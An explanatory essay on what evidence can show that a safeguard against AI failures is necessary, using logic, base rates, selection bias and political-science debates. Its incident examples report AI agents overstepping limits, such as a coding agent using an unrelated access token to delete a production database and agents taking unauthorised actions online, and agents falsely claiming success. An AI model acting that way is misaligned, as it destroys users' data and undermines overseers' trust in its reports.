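# Evidence that a safeguard is necessary to prevent AI failures

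## What does it mean to call a safeguard necessary?

In AI safety, a safeguard is any practice, rule or device meant to stop an AI system from causing a given failure. Examples include a filter on a chatbot's answers and a rule that a person must approve payments by an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools). When an AI system does harm, investigators, developers and campaigners often conclude that a missing safeguard would have prevented it. When a system runs without trouble, its operators may credit an existing safeguard. Both conclusions depend on what would have happened in the same case with the safeguard added or removed, which nobody observed. Philosophers and statisticians call this the counterfactual. People mean quite different things by such conclusions, and how well evidence can support one depends on what its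 author means.

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, lost the production database its customers depend on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469*. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had encountered a credential mismatch while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, complained that Railway's programming interface had deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. His first demand to the industry was that "Destructive operations must require confirmation that cannot be auto-completed by an agent."

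That is a claim of necessity, and it could mean several things. Crane may mean that a confirmation step would have saved his database that Friday. He may mean that an agent with access to such an interface will eventually destroy something (he calls the outcome "inevitable"), or only that such accidents happen more often without confirmation than with it. Or he may see confirmation as one part of a set of safeguards, since he also demands narrower tokens, backups stored elsewhere, published recovery terms, and enforcement that doesn't rely on written instructions to the model. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

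### Necessary and sufficient conditions

In logic, a condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it. Water is necessary for human life but not sufficient. The desired outcome of a safeguard is the absence of a failure, so a safeguard is strictly necessary if the failure always occurs without it, and sufficient if the failure never occurs with it.

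The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) gives the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's rule that B is necessary for A exactly when the absence of B is sufficient for the absence of A. By this rule, the confirmation step is necessary for avoiding failure exactly when its absence is sufficient for failure.

1. The step is necessary to avoid failure. In other words, every case without a failure has the step.
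2. A case that lacks the step therefore cannot be a case without a failure.
3. So every case that lacks the step ends in failure, which means that the absence of the step is sufficient for failure.

The steps also work in reverse, so "the safeguard is necessary to avoid failure" and "its absence is sufficient for failure" are equivalent. Anyone who asserts the first in its strict sense also asserts the second, which sounds much bolder. Few people would say that leaving out a confirmation prompt is enough by itself to destroy a database, because an agent must also hold a working token and decide to delete something.

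The same rule turns "the safeguard is sufficient to avoid failure" into "the failure can happen only if the safeguard is absent", and this is often closer to what people mean after an accident. Fortune (2026) reported on a developer named Grigorev, whose AI agent erased the live database of his course website. He wrote afterwards that, by letting the agent make and execute changes from start to finish, he had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion. Grigorev is claiming that the checks would have been enough that day. He could be right even if most people who work without such checks never lose anything, and even if some other precaution would have served him equally well. In conversation, people easily move from "it would have prevented this" to "it was necessary", although the two claims need different evidence.

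Philosophers have also objected that if "necessary" only records which things occur together, the textbook definitions count far too many things as necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on the standard logical treatment, the sun's being made of gas is a necessary condition of elephants' having four legs, because both statements are true. The encyclopedia distinguishes a *reason why* something happened from a *reason for thinking that* it happened. Its example is a man called Lambert, whose presence goes with good seminars. His contributions may make the seminars good, or he may be good at picking which ones to attend and contribute nothing. Similarly, a confirmation step may stop failures, or it may only be a mark of careful teams that would have avoided them anyway. People who call a safeguard necessary mean that it is a reason why, so that changing it would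 change the outcome. A record of which things occurred together does not settle whether that is true.

### A hundred invented deployments

Suppose 100 companies each deploy the same kind of AI agent, and researchers track each deployment for the same length of time. The failure is that the agent deletes live data that nobody wanted deleted. Each deployment is a case, meaning one unit in which the failure could have happened, whether or not it did. In 60 deployments, the agent acts alone, and 12 of these fail. The other 40 have a human confirmation step, and 1 of these fails.

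| | Failure | No failure | Total | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation step | 12 | 48 (refute strict necessity) | 60 | 20% |
| With the confirmation step | 1 (refutes strict sufficiency) | 39 | 40 | 2.5% |

If the step were strictly necessary, every unprotected deployment would have failed, but 48 did not. A single such case would be enough to refute the claim. The step was not strictly sufficient either, because one protected deployment failed. Perhaps a tired employee approved a deletion without reading the prompt.

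The remaining two cells refute neither claim. PocketOS belongs in one of them, because the safeguard was absent and the failure occurred. Even after a thousand more cases like it, strict necessity and strict sufficiency could both be true or both be false.

So the confirmation step in the table is neither necessary nor sufficient, but that does not make it useless. The unprotected deployments failed eight times as often as the protected ones. If the 40 protected deployments had failed at the unprotected rate, 8 would have failed instead of 1. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a similar lesson from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Leveson's point is that engineers must look beyond the reliability of single components to the whole system, which is compatible with wanting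 components that work. The strict definitions give clear tests, but almost no real safeguard would pass them, and people usually want to know something weaker about a safeguard.

### Weaker and narrower readings

The obvious way to weaken the claim is to make it probabilistic: the failure is more likely without the safeguard than with it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, read incident reports in this way. They take a report to claim that an agent causes the harm more often when a certain hazard is present than when it is absent, and for a model M they write the difference as

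τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)].

Here h is the harm, H is the hazard that the report blames, and ¬H is its absence. The "do" means that an experimenter sets the hazard rather than finding it there, which addresses the worry about the two Lamberts. A report is correct for the model if τ_M is greater than zero. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran agents based on five current models in them. The agents caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. This strongly supports the probabilistic claim. But 67% to 82% of the runs with the hazard ended without harm, so the same reports would be false on the strict reading.

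A probabilistic claim compares the two rows of the table, so no single case can refute it. In the invented data the rows differ by 17.5 percentage points, but this difference is only observational, because nobody assigned the confirmation step to some companies and withheld it from others.

A claim can also be about a kind of system or about one event. "Agents with access to production data need a confirmation step" is a general claim, while "A confirmation step would have saved PocketOS" is about a single case, and neither follows from the other. The general claim can hold even if some of the 12 unprotected failures would have happened anyway because the person at the keyboard would have clicked "yes". A confirmation step might also have rescued one company because of something unusual about its setup, yet would do little for most others. Causal theorists use two measures for single-case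 questions. The probability of necessity is the share of unprotected failures that the safeguard would have prevented, and the probability of sufficiency is the share of protected, failure-free cases that would have failed without it.

Writers on incidents often generalize from a single case without saying so. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes the PocketOS incident and then advises all engineering leaders that destructive operations must require human confirmation through a separate channel. This may well be good advice, but the article supports it mainly with that one deletion, which is little evidence of how other companies fare without the confirmation step.

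Conversely, evidence about the general claim can't fully settle what caused a particular incident. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. According to the incident report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions, but wiped nothing in 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database instead. These results support the report's explanation as an account of what such agents tend to do. They can't fully settle what happened at Replit because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, they had no access to the company's logs.

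A safeguard may be necessary on its own, or it may belong to a set of which at least one is necessary. Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, a legal commentary on PocketOS, lists four failings: a token with too many permissions, no confirmation before destructive actions, backups stored beside the data, and no human approval for irreversible operations. If fixing any one of them would have saved the data, then no single fix was necessary, and we can say only that PocketOS needed at least one. Wang and colleagues found a small experimental parallel when they tested defences. The five models caused no harm when a user had to confirm actions, and none when software tracked where data flowed. In those runs either defence was enough, so neither was necessary when the other was in place.

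The word "cause" needs the same care. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed that a cause is typically a necessary part of a set of conditions that together produce the effect, though the part is not enough alone and other sets could produce the same effect. The missing confirmation step looks like a cause of this sort. It could not delete anything by itself, but it was enough when combined with a powerful token and an agent determined to "fix" a mismatch, and other combinations could have led to the same loss. Leveson's definition of a hazard, which Dobbe quotes, likewise refers to a set of conditions that leads to an accident when combined with the worst surrounding circumstances. Dobbe also reports her complaint that the search for a "root cause" tends to isolate technical faults and operator errors and to miss the wider system that let them lead to an accident.

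The last distinction, between a necessary safeguard and a merely helpful one, seems to require a standard for how much failure is acceptable. A safeguard that cuts failures from 20% to 19% satisfies the probabilistic claim, since the difference is above zero, but hardly anyone would call it necessary. If a company can tolerate failure in at most 5% of its deployments, and the two rows of the invented table are its only options, then it needs the confirmation step, assuming the step accounts for the whole difference in rates. A company that can tolerate 25% would find the step useful but could do without it. On this reading, "necessary" means "necessary to keep failures below a certain level", and two people who agree on every figure can still disagree about whether a safeguard is necessary because they have different levels in mind.

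### Failure, alternative, period and unit

Whichever reading someone chooses, the claim stays incomplete until it includes four further details, and accounts of incidents often leave some of them out.

Whether a safeguard is necessary depends partly on what counts as a failure. When Crane published his post, he had restored PocketOS from a three-month-old backup and reported that newer reservations were gone. Railway later recovered the database, and its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was running again with all its data. PocketOS counts as a failure if the term covers any unwanted deletion or more than a day of disruption, but not, on Railway's account, if it covers only permanent data loss. Under that narrower definition, PocketOS belongs in another column of the table.

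The choice of what counts as a failure can change a whole set of results. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests in July 2026 in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access allowed and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. Agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, and investigators found no resulting harm. If any unauthorised action counts as a failure, there were 10 failures, and the other 112 runs show that the missing safeguards were not strictly necessary to prevent one. There were no failures to explain if only real-world harm counts. The article sensibly warns against reading the figure as a failure rate for products on sale, which have their safeguards on.

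The alternative is what would be there in place of the safeguard. Crane compared a confirmation step with an interface that deletes immediately and permanently. Railway chose a different remedy. According to Abdelwahab, every deletion through the interface can now be undone for 48 hours, as was already the case on the company's dashboard. He concludes that "this issue can't happen moving forward", which is a claim of strict sufficiency. The claim seems plausible for preventing permanent loss if somebody notices the deletion within two days. It is much less plausible for preventing an agent from taking a live service offline on a Saturday morning, since a delay before final erasure does not stop the agent from giving the order. The delay also changes the case for a confirmation step, which now has to improve on a system where deletions can be undone.

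Whether failure is inevitable also depends on the period the claim covers. The 48 unprotected deployments without a failure refute the claim that every such deployment fails within the time of observation, but not the claim that every one fails eventually, because they could still fail later. If "inevitable" has no time limit, no finite record could prove it wrong, which counts against the claim.

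The unit makes the largest numerical difference. Suppose an agent without a safeguard has a 1% chance of failing in each run. Someone who looks at single runs will find that 99 in 100 go well, and may decide that the safeguard is superfluous. But a deployment consists of many runs. If they are independent, the chance that 500 runs all go well is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one failure is

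1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%.

Without the safeguard, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 69 runs. The safeguard is therefore unneeded in nearly every run, but close to strictly necessary for getting through 500 runs without a failure. Whether it is sufficient also depends on the number of runs. A safeguard that stops 99 in every 100 failures lowers the chance of failure per run from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of at least one failure over 500 runs is still about 4.9%.

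The result depends heavily on the assumption that runs fail independently. Suppose instead that one deployment in a hundred has a faulty setting that makes every run fail, while the other ninety-nine never fail. The average failure rate per run is still 1%, but a company picked at random now has only a 1% chance of any failure over its 500 runs. Real agents probably fall between these two cases, since runs that share a model, a prompt and permissions also share their weaknesses.

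The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found six, or about one in 23,500, that had led to unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, across three incidents. Anthropic says that the models in the affected evaluations ran without the classifiers and monitoring it normally uses to prevent misuse. If the other runs also lacked them, then more than 99.99% of runs led to no known unauthorised access without these safeguards, which would make the safeguards look unnecessary. But if the whole testing programme is counted as a single case, that case was a failure, because it led to break-ins at three organisations. Neither way of counting shows whether the classifiers and monitoring would have stopped those break-ins.

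## What can a collection of failures show?

Anthropic also had records of the evaluation runs that went well, so it could report that only six of its 141,006 runs had led to unauthorised access. Most people who argue about AI safeguards have records only of failures, collected from news stories, court filings and company post-mortems, and they look for what the failures have in common. If a safeguard was missing from all of them, it can seem necessary.

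Methodologists call it selection on the outcome when someone chooses or records cases based on whether they ended in failure. In the invented data, someone who collects only the failures among the 100 deployments has 13 cases, 12 without the human confirmation step and 1 with it. This collection leaves out the 48 unprotected and 39 protected deployments in which nothing went wrong.

Those 48 deployments refuted the claim that the step is strictly necessary. A file of failures can't contain a case like them, because every case in it failed. The file would therefore be consistent with the claim whether or not the claim were true, so it can't test the claim, however large it grows.

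The same file does test whether the safeguard is strictly sufficient, meaning that it always prevents failure. The file should include any failure that occurred despite the safeguard, unless the compiler overlooked it. It includes one, so the safeguard is not strictly sufficient. If all 13 failures had occurred without the safeguard, the claim of sufficiency would have passed a test that it could have failed.

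A file of successes, by contrast, can show whether a safeguard is necessary, because it would include any success without one, but it cannot show whether the safeguard is sufficient. In the invented data, 48 of the 87 successes had no confirmation step, so the step was not strictly necessary. Testing for strict necessity therefore means looking at systems that succeeded, though after an accident people tend to look at the ones that failed.

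### The base rate of the safeguard

Few people would defend the strict claims for long. The probabilistic claim is that the safeguard makes failure less likely, and how well a collection of failures supports it depends on the safeguard's base rate, meaning the share of all cases, failed or not, in which the safeguard was present. In the invented data, 12 of the 13 failures (92%) lacked the step, but we can't judge how strong that evidence is without the base rate.

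Suppose that the step made no difference. The failures would then be like a random draw from all the deployments, and each would lack the step with the same probability as any other deployment. In the invented data, that probability is 60%. If we treat the 13 failures as independent draws, the chance that 12 or more of them lack the step is

13 × 0.6^12 × 0.4 + 0.6^13 ≈ 1.3%.

Coincidence is a poor explanation here. But suppose that 90 of the 100 deployments had lacked the step and that the 13 failures were exactly the same. The chance is now

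13 × 0.9^12 × 0.1 + 0.9^13 ≈ 62%,

and the file is about what we would expect from a useless safeguard.

Knowing the base rate also makes it possible to compare the two failure rates. The odds that a failure was unprotected are 12 to 1, and the odds that a deployment was unprotected are 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. Dividing 12 by 1.5 shows that unprotected deployments failed 8 times as often as protected ones. The table gives the results for three base rates, each with 100 deployments and the same 13 failures.

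| Deployments without the step | Failure rate without it | Failure rate with it | Chance of 12 or more unprotected failures if the step did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 90 | 13.3% | 10% | 62% |
| 96 | 12.5% | 25% | 91% |

In the last row, protected deployments failed at twice the rate of unprotected ones, even though 12 of the 13 failures lacked the step. The 25% is weak evidence because it comes from one failure among four deployments. A campaigner who has only the 13 failures cannot tell which row matches the actual deployments.

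Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* cites John Stuart Mill, who made the same point about English weather in the nineteenth century. Westerly winds in England blow about twice as often as easterly ones, so we would expect rain to coincide with westerly winds about twice as often even if wind and rain were unrelated. Rain would have to coincide with westerly winds more often than that to suggest a connection.

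### The dispute in political science

Political scientists have argued for decades about selecting cases by their outcome. Wars, revolutions and economic miracles are rare, so researchers tend to study the ones that happened. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, objected that a researcher who looks only at countries with the outcome collects "only half the information needed". The researcher learns what those countries have in common, but not whether countries without the outcome have it too.

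One of Geddes's examples concerns economic growth. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast while their governments tightly controlled workers and unions, and many concluded that repressing labour contributes to growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. In this wider sample, slow-growing countries repressed labour as often as fast-growing ones. She did not claim to have disproved the theory, because a simple comparison of two variables leaves out other influences that might be hiding a real effect.

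Geddes also found that researchers can select on the outcome without meaning to. Specialists on East Asia had chosen countries by region, but the region was growing unusually fast, so their sample was skewed much like one chosen for growth. A security consultant who generalises from her own clients may have the same problem if they mostly call her after something has gone wrong.

In *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba similarly advised researchers to pick cases so that the suspected cause varies, without regard to how the cases turned out. For AI agents, this means choosing some deployments with a confirmation step and some without, and only then finding out which failed.

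Selecting cases by their outcome can also make a real cause look weaker than it is. *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) illustrates this with a plot of 'civicness' against the performance of regional governments. Across all the regions, each extra point of civicness goes with 0.77 extra points of performance. Among only the regions that perform well, the slope falls to 0.18. Regions with low civicness enter this smaller sample only if something else has raised their performance, which hides much of the effect of civicness.

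The same thing could happen to a safeguard that makes accidents milder. Suppose that a database accepts only serious accidents. It will include protected systems only when something else made the accident serious despite the safeguard. A researcher who compares the severity of accidents with and without the safeguard in that database may find little difference and wrongly conclude that the safeguard achieves little.

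Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, defends studying only cases in which the outcome occurred, if the aim is to test whether a condition is necessary. If a state crisis is necessary for social revolution, then every revolution must come with a state crisis. The right way to test this is to take revolutions, ideally a random sample, and check whether each one had a crisis. Crises without revolutions are irrelevant, because a necessary condition only makes the outcome possible. Dion adds that a handful of revolutions may be enough, provided that the rival hypothesis predicts something clearly different.

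Dion is right about this, but his rule concerns conditions that are necessary for the outcome the researcher selected. In a collection of AI failures, the selected outcome is failure, and the condition under test is the absence of the safeguard. The collection can therefore test whether the safeguard's absence is necessary for failure, that is, whether the safeguard is sufficient to prevent it. To test whether the safeguard is necessary to avoid failure, Dion's rule requires a collection of successes. His defence therefore doesn't support inferring necessity from a collection of failures, and on that point he and Geddes do not really disagree.

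### Lebow's thirteen crises

Dion's best example comes from the study of deterrence. In *Between Peace and War* (1981), Richard Lebow examined 13 crises in which one state tested another's commitment to defend something. He listed four requirements for successful deterrence: the defending state must define its commitment carefully, communicate it, be able to defend it, and be willing to do so. The defender had met all four requirements in 8 of the crises. The 5 exceptions were Morocco in 1905–1906, Bosnia in 1908–1909, the Rhineland in 1936, Munich in 1938 and Berlin in 1948.

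Each crisis counts as a failure of deterrence, since a deterred challenger would not have started one. Treating the four requirements as the safeguard, Lebow had 8 failures with the safeguard in place and 5 without it.

Lebow took the 8 cases as evidence against deterrence theory, because the defenders had met all of the theory's requirements and the challengers went ahead anyway. Dion replies that this refutes only the claim that the requirements are sufficient. Lebow himself had presented them as necessary conditions in the theory, and meeting a necessary condition does not guarantee success.

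Dion then considers the 5 crises in which the requirements were not met. If the requirements are necessary, deterrence should fail whenever they are missing, and it failed in all 5. Dion concludes that, ironically, Lebow's results support the theory.

That seems too generous. As Dion himself points out, Lebow's data contain only crises, so the 5 could not have turned out any other way. If a challenger had left a vague and indefensible commitment alone, there would have been no crisis, and the case would not be on Lebow's list, even though it would refute the theory. To test necessity, Lebow would have needed cases of successful deterrence, and Dion notes that Lebow did not examine any.

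The proportion of 5 in 13 is no more informative by itself. If defenders met all four requirements in nearly every dispute, 5 failures without all four would be surprisingly many, and the requirements would look valuable. If defenders rarely met them, 8 failures with all four in place would be surprisingly many. We can't tell which is the case because Lebow's list doesn't show how often defenders met the requirements across all disputes.

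### Conditions that are always missing

Even where a collection of failures is the right test, passing it can show very little. Dion gives the example of graduation ceremonies, which take place before every presidential election, though nobody thinks that elections require them. Comparing election years with other years does not reliably separate necessary conditions from unnecessary ones. It would rule out oxygen, which elections need, because oxygen is present in both kinds of year. It would also leave in election-night television programmes, which accompany elections and hardly anything else but are not needed to hold one.

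With AI safeguards, the most likely source of error is that the safeguard is new. A safeguard that nobody has installed yet is missing from every recorded failure, so it passes the test of sufficiency perfectly even if it is useless. It is also missing from every success, but a collection of failures doesn't include those.

Vague definitions cause similar trouble. Dion warns that sceptics will not accept a claim about "domestic crises" if the standard for a crisis can stretch to fit any case. Words such as "adequate" or "effective" create the same problem for safeguards. If investigators call oversight inadequate whenever a failure gets past it, "adequate oversight prevents failure" becomes true by definition. To avoid this, investigators would have to decide what counts as having the safeguard before they look at how each case ended.

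### Comparing the two rates

Sekhon asked how the dispute changes when the claim is probabilistic. His example is Theda Skocpol's theory, from a study of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, that military pressure from abroad helps cause revolutions. Geddes checked the theory against Latin American history. She found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the next 20 years, one defeat followed by a revolution (Bolivia, defeated in 1935, with a revolution in 1952), and two revolutions without a recent defeat (Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979). Geddes concluded that Skocpol would have reached different conclusions from a broader range of cases.

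If the classifications are correct, so is this verdict on the strict claims. The seven defeats without a revolution show that defeat is not sufficient for revolution, and Mexico and Nicaragua show that it is not necessary. But Sekhon points out that testing a probabilistic theory requires comparing the chance of revolution given a defeat with the chance of revolution without one. The first is 1 in 8. Calculating the second requires a count of the periods with neither a defeat nor a revolution, which Geddes had simply labelled "all others". Sekhon divided history into 20-year blocks and found about 34 or 67 with neither, depending on which countries he included. The chance of revolution without a defeat was therefore about 1 in 18 or 1 in 34. Either way, revolutions were more common after defeats, as Skocpol's theory would predict.

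This evidence is thin, because the 1 in 8 figure depends on Bolivia alone and Sekhon says it isn't obvious how to decide whether the difference is statistically significant. More importantly, nobody could make the comparison until someone had counted the uneventful periods. So Sekhon agrees with Geddes that Skocpol's way of choosing cases was flawed, though he thinks Geddes misread her own data.

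A difference between the two rates also does not establish a cause. Weak states may be more likely both to suffer attack and to have revolutions, so defeats and revolutions could go together even if neither caused the other. Similarly, if careful companies are the ones that install confirmation steps, their care may explain a lower failure rate. A collection of failures is therefore not enough to support a probabilistic claim about a safeguard. It lacks the successes needed to compare the rates, and even that comparison would not show the effect of the safeguard itself.

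### Fifty-two AI incidents

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to draw a lesson about runtime safeguards from AI failures. It argues that developers rely too heavily on training models to behave well, and that safety should come mainly from the "harness", the software that connects a model to the outside world. A harness can filter a model's inputs and outputs, require permission before the model uses a tool, confine it to a sealed environment and monitor its actions.

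To support this, they gathered 52 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents and language models. The earliest involves Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched in March 2016, and the collection runs to January 2026. The incidents came from academic papers, researchers' disclosures of security flaws, security vendors' reports, news stories, and databases of vulnerabilities and incidents. For each one, they used the public record to judge whether a harness with several layers of defence could have blocked or contained the failure.

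Ng and colleagues judged that a working layer of the harness could have fully prevented 40 of the 52 incidents and partly prevented 11. They attributed only one, involving Meta's CICERO system, mainly to the model's own goals. They also marked one case as disputed and cautioned that the survey points to a pattern in how such systems are built but does not prove what caused each incident.

That caveat is fair, but it covers only the possibility that judgements about single incidents are wrong. Even if all 52 judgements were right, the survey could not show that these layers are necessary, because it includes no system that ran without them and came to no harm.

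If the survey's judgements are correct and none of the 52 systems had the relevant safeguard in working order, then 40 in 52, or 77%, is an estimate of the probability of necessity, the share of unprotected failures that the safeguard would have prevented. The estimate applies only to this collection of incidents, and to the whole bundle of safeguards rather than any one of them. The more kinds of safeguard the bundle includes, the easier it is to find one that fits a given failure.

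The 77% warrants caution. Ng and colleagues ask in one place whether a harness "could have" prevented the incident and in another whether it "would have", and the first test is much easier to meet. They also knew how each incident had ended and were arguing for harnesses. Their article does not report how often independent coders agreed. The reference to a functional layer also raises the problem of vague definitions. If an attacker got round a system's filter, the incident is a protected failure and counts against the filter, but a coder who reasons that a functional filter would have stopped the attack will count it in the filter's favour.

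The single incident blamed on the model's goals is even harder to interpret. When training leads a model to refuse a dangerous request, there is no incident to report, so the survey would look the same however many harms training had prevented. It therefore cannot show that training matters less than the harness, although the article suggests this when it says that the model's training was "either irrelevant or counterproductive" in its leading examples. Either one might also have been enough to prevent some of the incidents.

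Another part of the article gives a rough idea of a base rate. Ng and colleagues examined 12 agent systems, including one built for benchmarking, to see which require checkable evidence, such as a passed test, before accepting that a task is complete. Two did, four did so partly and six did not. They also collected 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a model or agent falsely claimed success, and identified a check that would have exposed each claim. But if full checks are as rare in general use as they are among these 12 systems, most false claims of success would come from systems without them even if the checks had no effect. The 12 systems are not a random sample of deployments, so they can't provide a measured rate, but they do give a reason to interpret the 32 cases cautiously.

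The survey does identify possible causes. For many of the failures it describes, a known kind of control seems to address what went wrong. Researchers can then test whether the lack of that control contributed to a failure, for instance by recreating the incident with and without it.

### What incident databases leave out

Ng and colleagues compiled their own list, but many researchers start from public databases. The best documented is the AI Incident Database, which had indexed more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Such databases are valuable for learning how AI systems go wrong but much less suited to measuring what a safeguard achieves.

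Hoffmann explains that the database depends on journalism, so it over-represents incidents that grab attention or bear on current debates. It contains little about harm that builds up gradually, such as the effect on education of relying on AI. She tested her classification of incidents on a random sample of 200 from the database. Random sampling prevents a researcher from picking convenient examples, but it can't correct for incidents that journalists never covered.

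This bias matters even for claims of sufficiency, which failures are best suited to testing. Dion warns researchers who test a necessary condition not to let it influence which cases they find. For example, if they think revolutions need charismatic leaders, they shouldn't choose revolutions that are famous for their leaders. Similarly, if reporters prefer stories about agents running with no human in control, they might cover the 12 unprotected failures in the invented data and miss the 1 protected failure. Every failure in the file would then lack the confirmation step, so the step would look sufficient even though it isn't.

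The database also includes failures that happened despite a safeguard, and these are among its most useful entries. Hoffmann describes how the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to look for cheating in an English test that immigrants to the United Kingdom had to pass. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS could declare a flagged result invalid. The software flagged 97% of the recordings, a rate that should have made the reviewers suspect a problem. They still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas based on their decisions. Human review was in place and didn't prevent the harm, so it is not strictly sufficient. The database can't show how often human review works, because reviewers who correct a machine's mistake do not make the news.

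The same gap affects conclusions about risk in general. Hoffmann writes that incidents have surged as more people use AI, which she says suggests that current ways of preventing harm may be falling short. That may be so, but if use triples while incidents double, the rate of incidents per use falls by a third. She also infers that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, since many incidents involve simple systems built for one purpose. But such systems may account for many incidents because there are many of them. To compare risks, we would need to know how many systems of each kind are in use and how heavily people use them.

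Calculating a failure rate requires the number of cases in which the failure could have happened, and an incident database has no natural source for that number. A company has a reason to announce a disaster that its customers have already noticed, but little reason to announce that its agent worked normally for another month, with or without a confirmation step. The number of failures is also uncertain, since Hoffmann notes that one entry in the database may cover a single harmful event or many related ones.

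Databases also differ in what they count as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires actual harm. If a confirmation step stops an agent from deleting a database, the event could therefore appear in one collection but not the other. In practice it may appear in neither, because no system for reporting near misses in AI is in wide use.

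Differences in detection and publicity also distort a collection of failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. If companies with strong safeguards also keep better logs, they will notice more of their own failures, which may make their safeguards look worse than they are. The safeguards may instead look too effective if those companies are also better at keeping their failures out of the press.

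Sidhu and colleagues hope that incident reports could reveal whether models "lacking certain safeguards" are "disproportionately implicated in harm". Showing this requires a comparison with the base rate, which no incident report contains. A form that recorded whether the safeguard was present would supply the 12 and the 1 in the invented data, but not the 60 and the 40 needed for the base rate.

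Getting those figures doesn't require tracking every success, because a random sample of the remaining cases is enough, as Geddes says of countries. Researchers could pick a few hundred deployments at random, ask each company whether it uses a confirmation step, and compare the share that do with the share of failures that had one. Hosting companies and model developers are better placed than journalists to draw that sample, because they also have customers whose agents have never been in the news.

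## How many cases are enough?

Many investigators can study only a handful of cases. Suppose a researcher picks five companies because they run an AI agent without a human confirmation step, and learns only afterwards that the agent deleted live data at all five. She can't compare failure rates, because her sample has no companies that use the step. But she can test the strict claim that every deployment without the step fails, because any of the five could have been a counterexample.

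### A run of failures

How strongly five failures support the strict claim depends on how surprising they would be if the claim were false. Take a rival hypothesis on which each unprotected deployment fails with probability q, independently of the others. If the strict claim is true, n unprotected cases all fail with probability 1. If the rival is true, they all fail with probability q^n. By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies the odds for the strict claim by the ratio of these two probabilities:

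new odds = old odds × (1/q)^n.

Someone who starts at even odds on the strict claim ends with a probability of 1/(1 + q^n) after n failures. Reaching 95% requires odds of 19 to 1. When q is 0.5, each failure doubles the odds, so four failures bring them to 16 to 1 (94%) and a fifth brings them to 32 to 1 (97%). When q is 0.9, each failure multiplies the odds by only 1.11, so reaching 95% takes 28 failures with no exceptions.

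| Failure rate under the rival (q) | Factor per failure | Failures needed for 95%, from even odds | Failures needed for 95%, from odds of 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 28 | 49 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 293 | 512 |

The number of cases needed here depends less on initial doubt than on the choice of rival claim. When q is 0.5, someone who initially gives the strict claim only a 1 in 10 chance needs three more cases than someone who starts undecided. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 23 cases for the undecided person.

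Dion made this calculation for Skocpol's theory that a state crisis is necessary for social revolution, against a rival hypothesis that half of all revolutions would have come with a crisis anyway (q = 0.5). He also got 94% after four cases and passed 95% with the fifth, and he concluded that a typical comparative study has about enough cases to meet ordinary statistical standards. For q = 0.9 he reports that 29 cases are needed, but the formula gives 28. He thought the harder objection to the theory was the suspicion that anyone who looked briefly could find a state crisis anywhere, which would put q close to 1.

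Dion selected cases in which the outcome had occurred, which for a safeguard means deployments that did not fail. His q then corresponds to the share of failure-free deployments that would have the step even if the strict claim were false. In the invented data, 39 of the 87 failure-free deployments (45%) have the step, and 20% of the deployments without the step fail. Sampling from either group would quickly show that the strict claim is false. But if nine in ten companies had the step as a matter of routine, many failure-free deployments with the step would be expected even if the claim were false, and a researcher would probably learn more from the few companies without it.

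Lebow's five crises, by contrast, do not change the odds, because he listed only failures. If someone had picked the same disputes without knowing how they ended, the five cases would have multiplied the odds by 32 relative to a rival hypothesis that gives each dispute a 0.5 chance of ending in failure.

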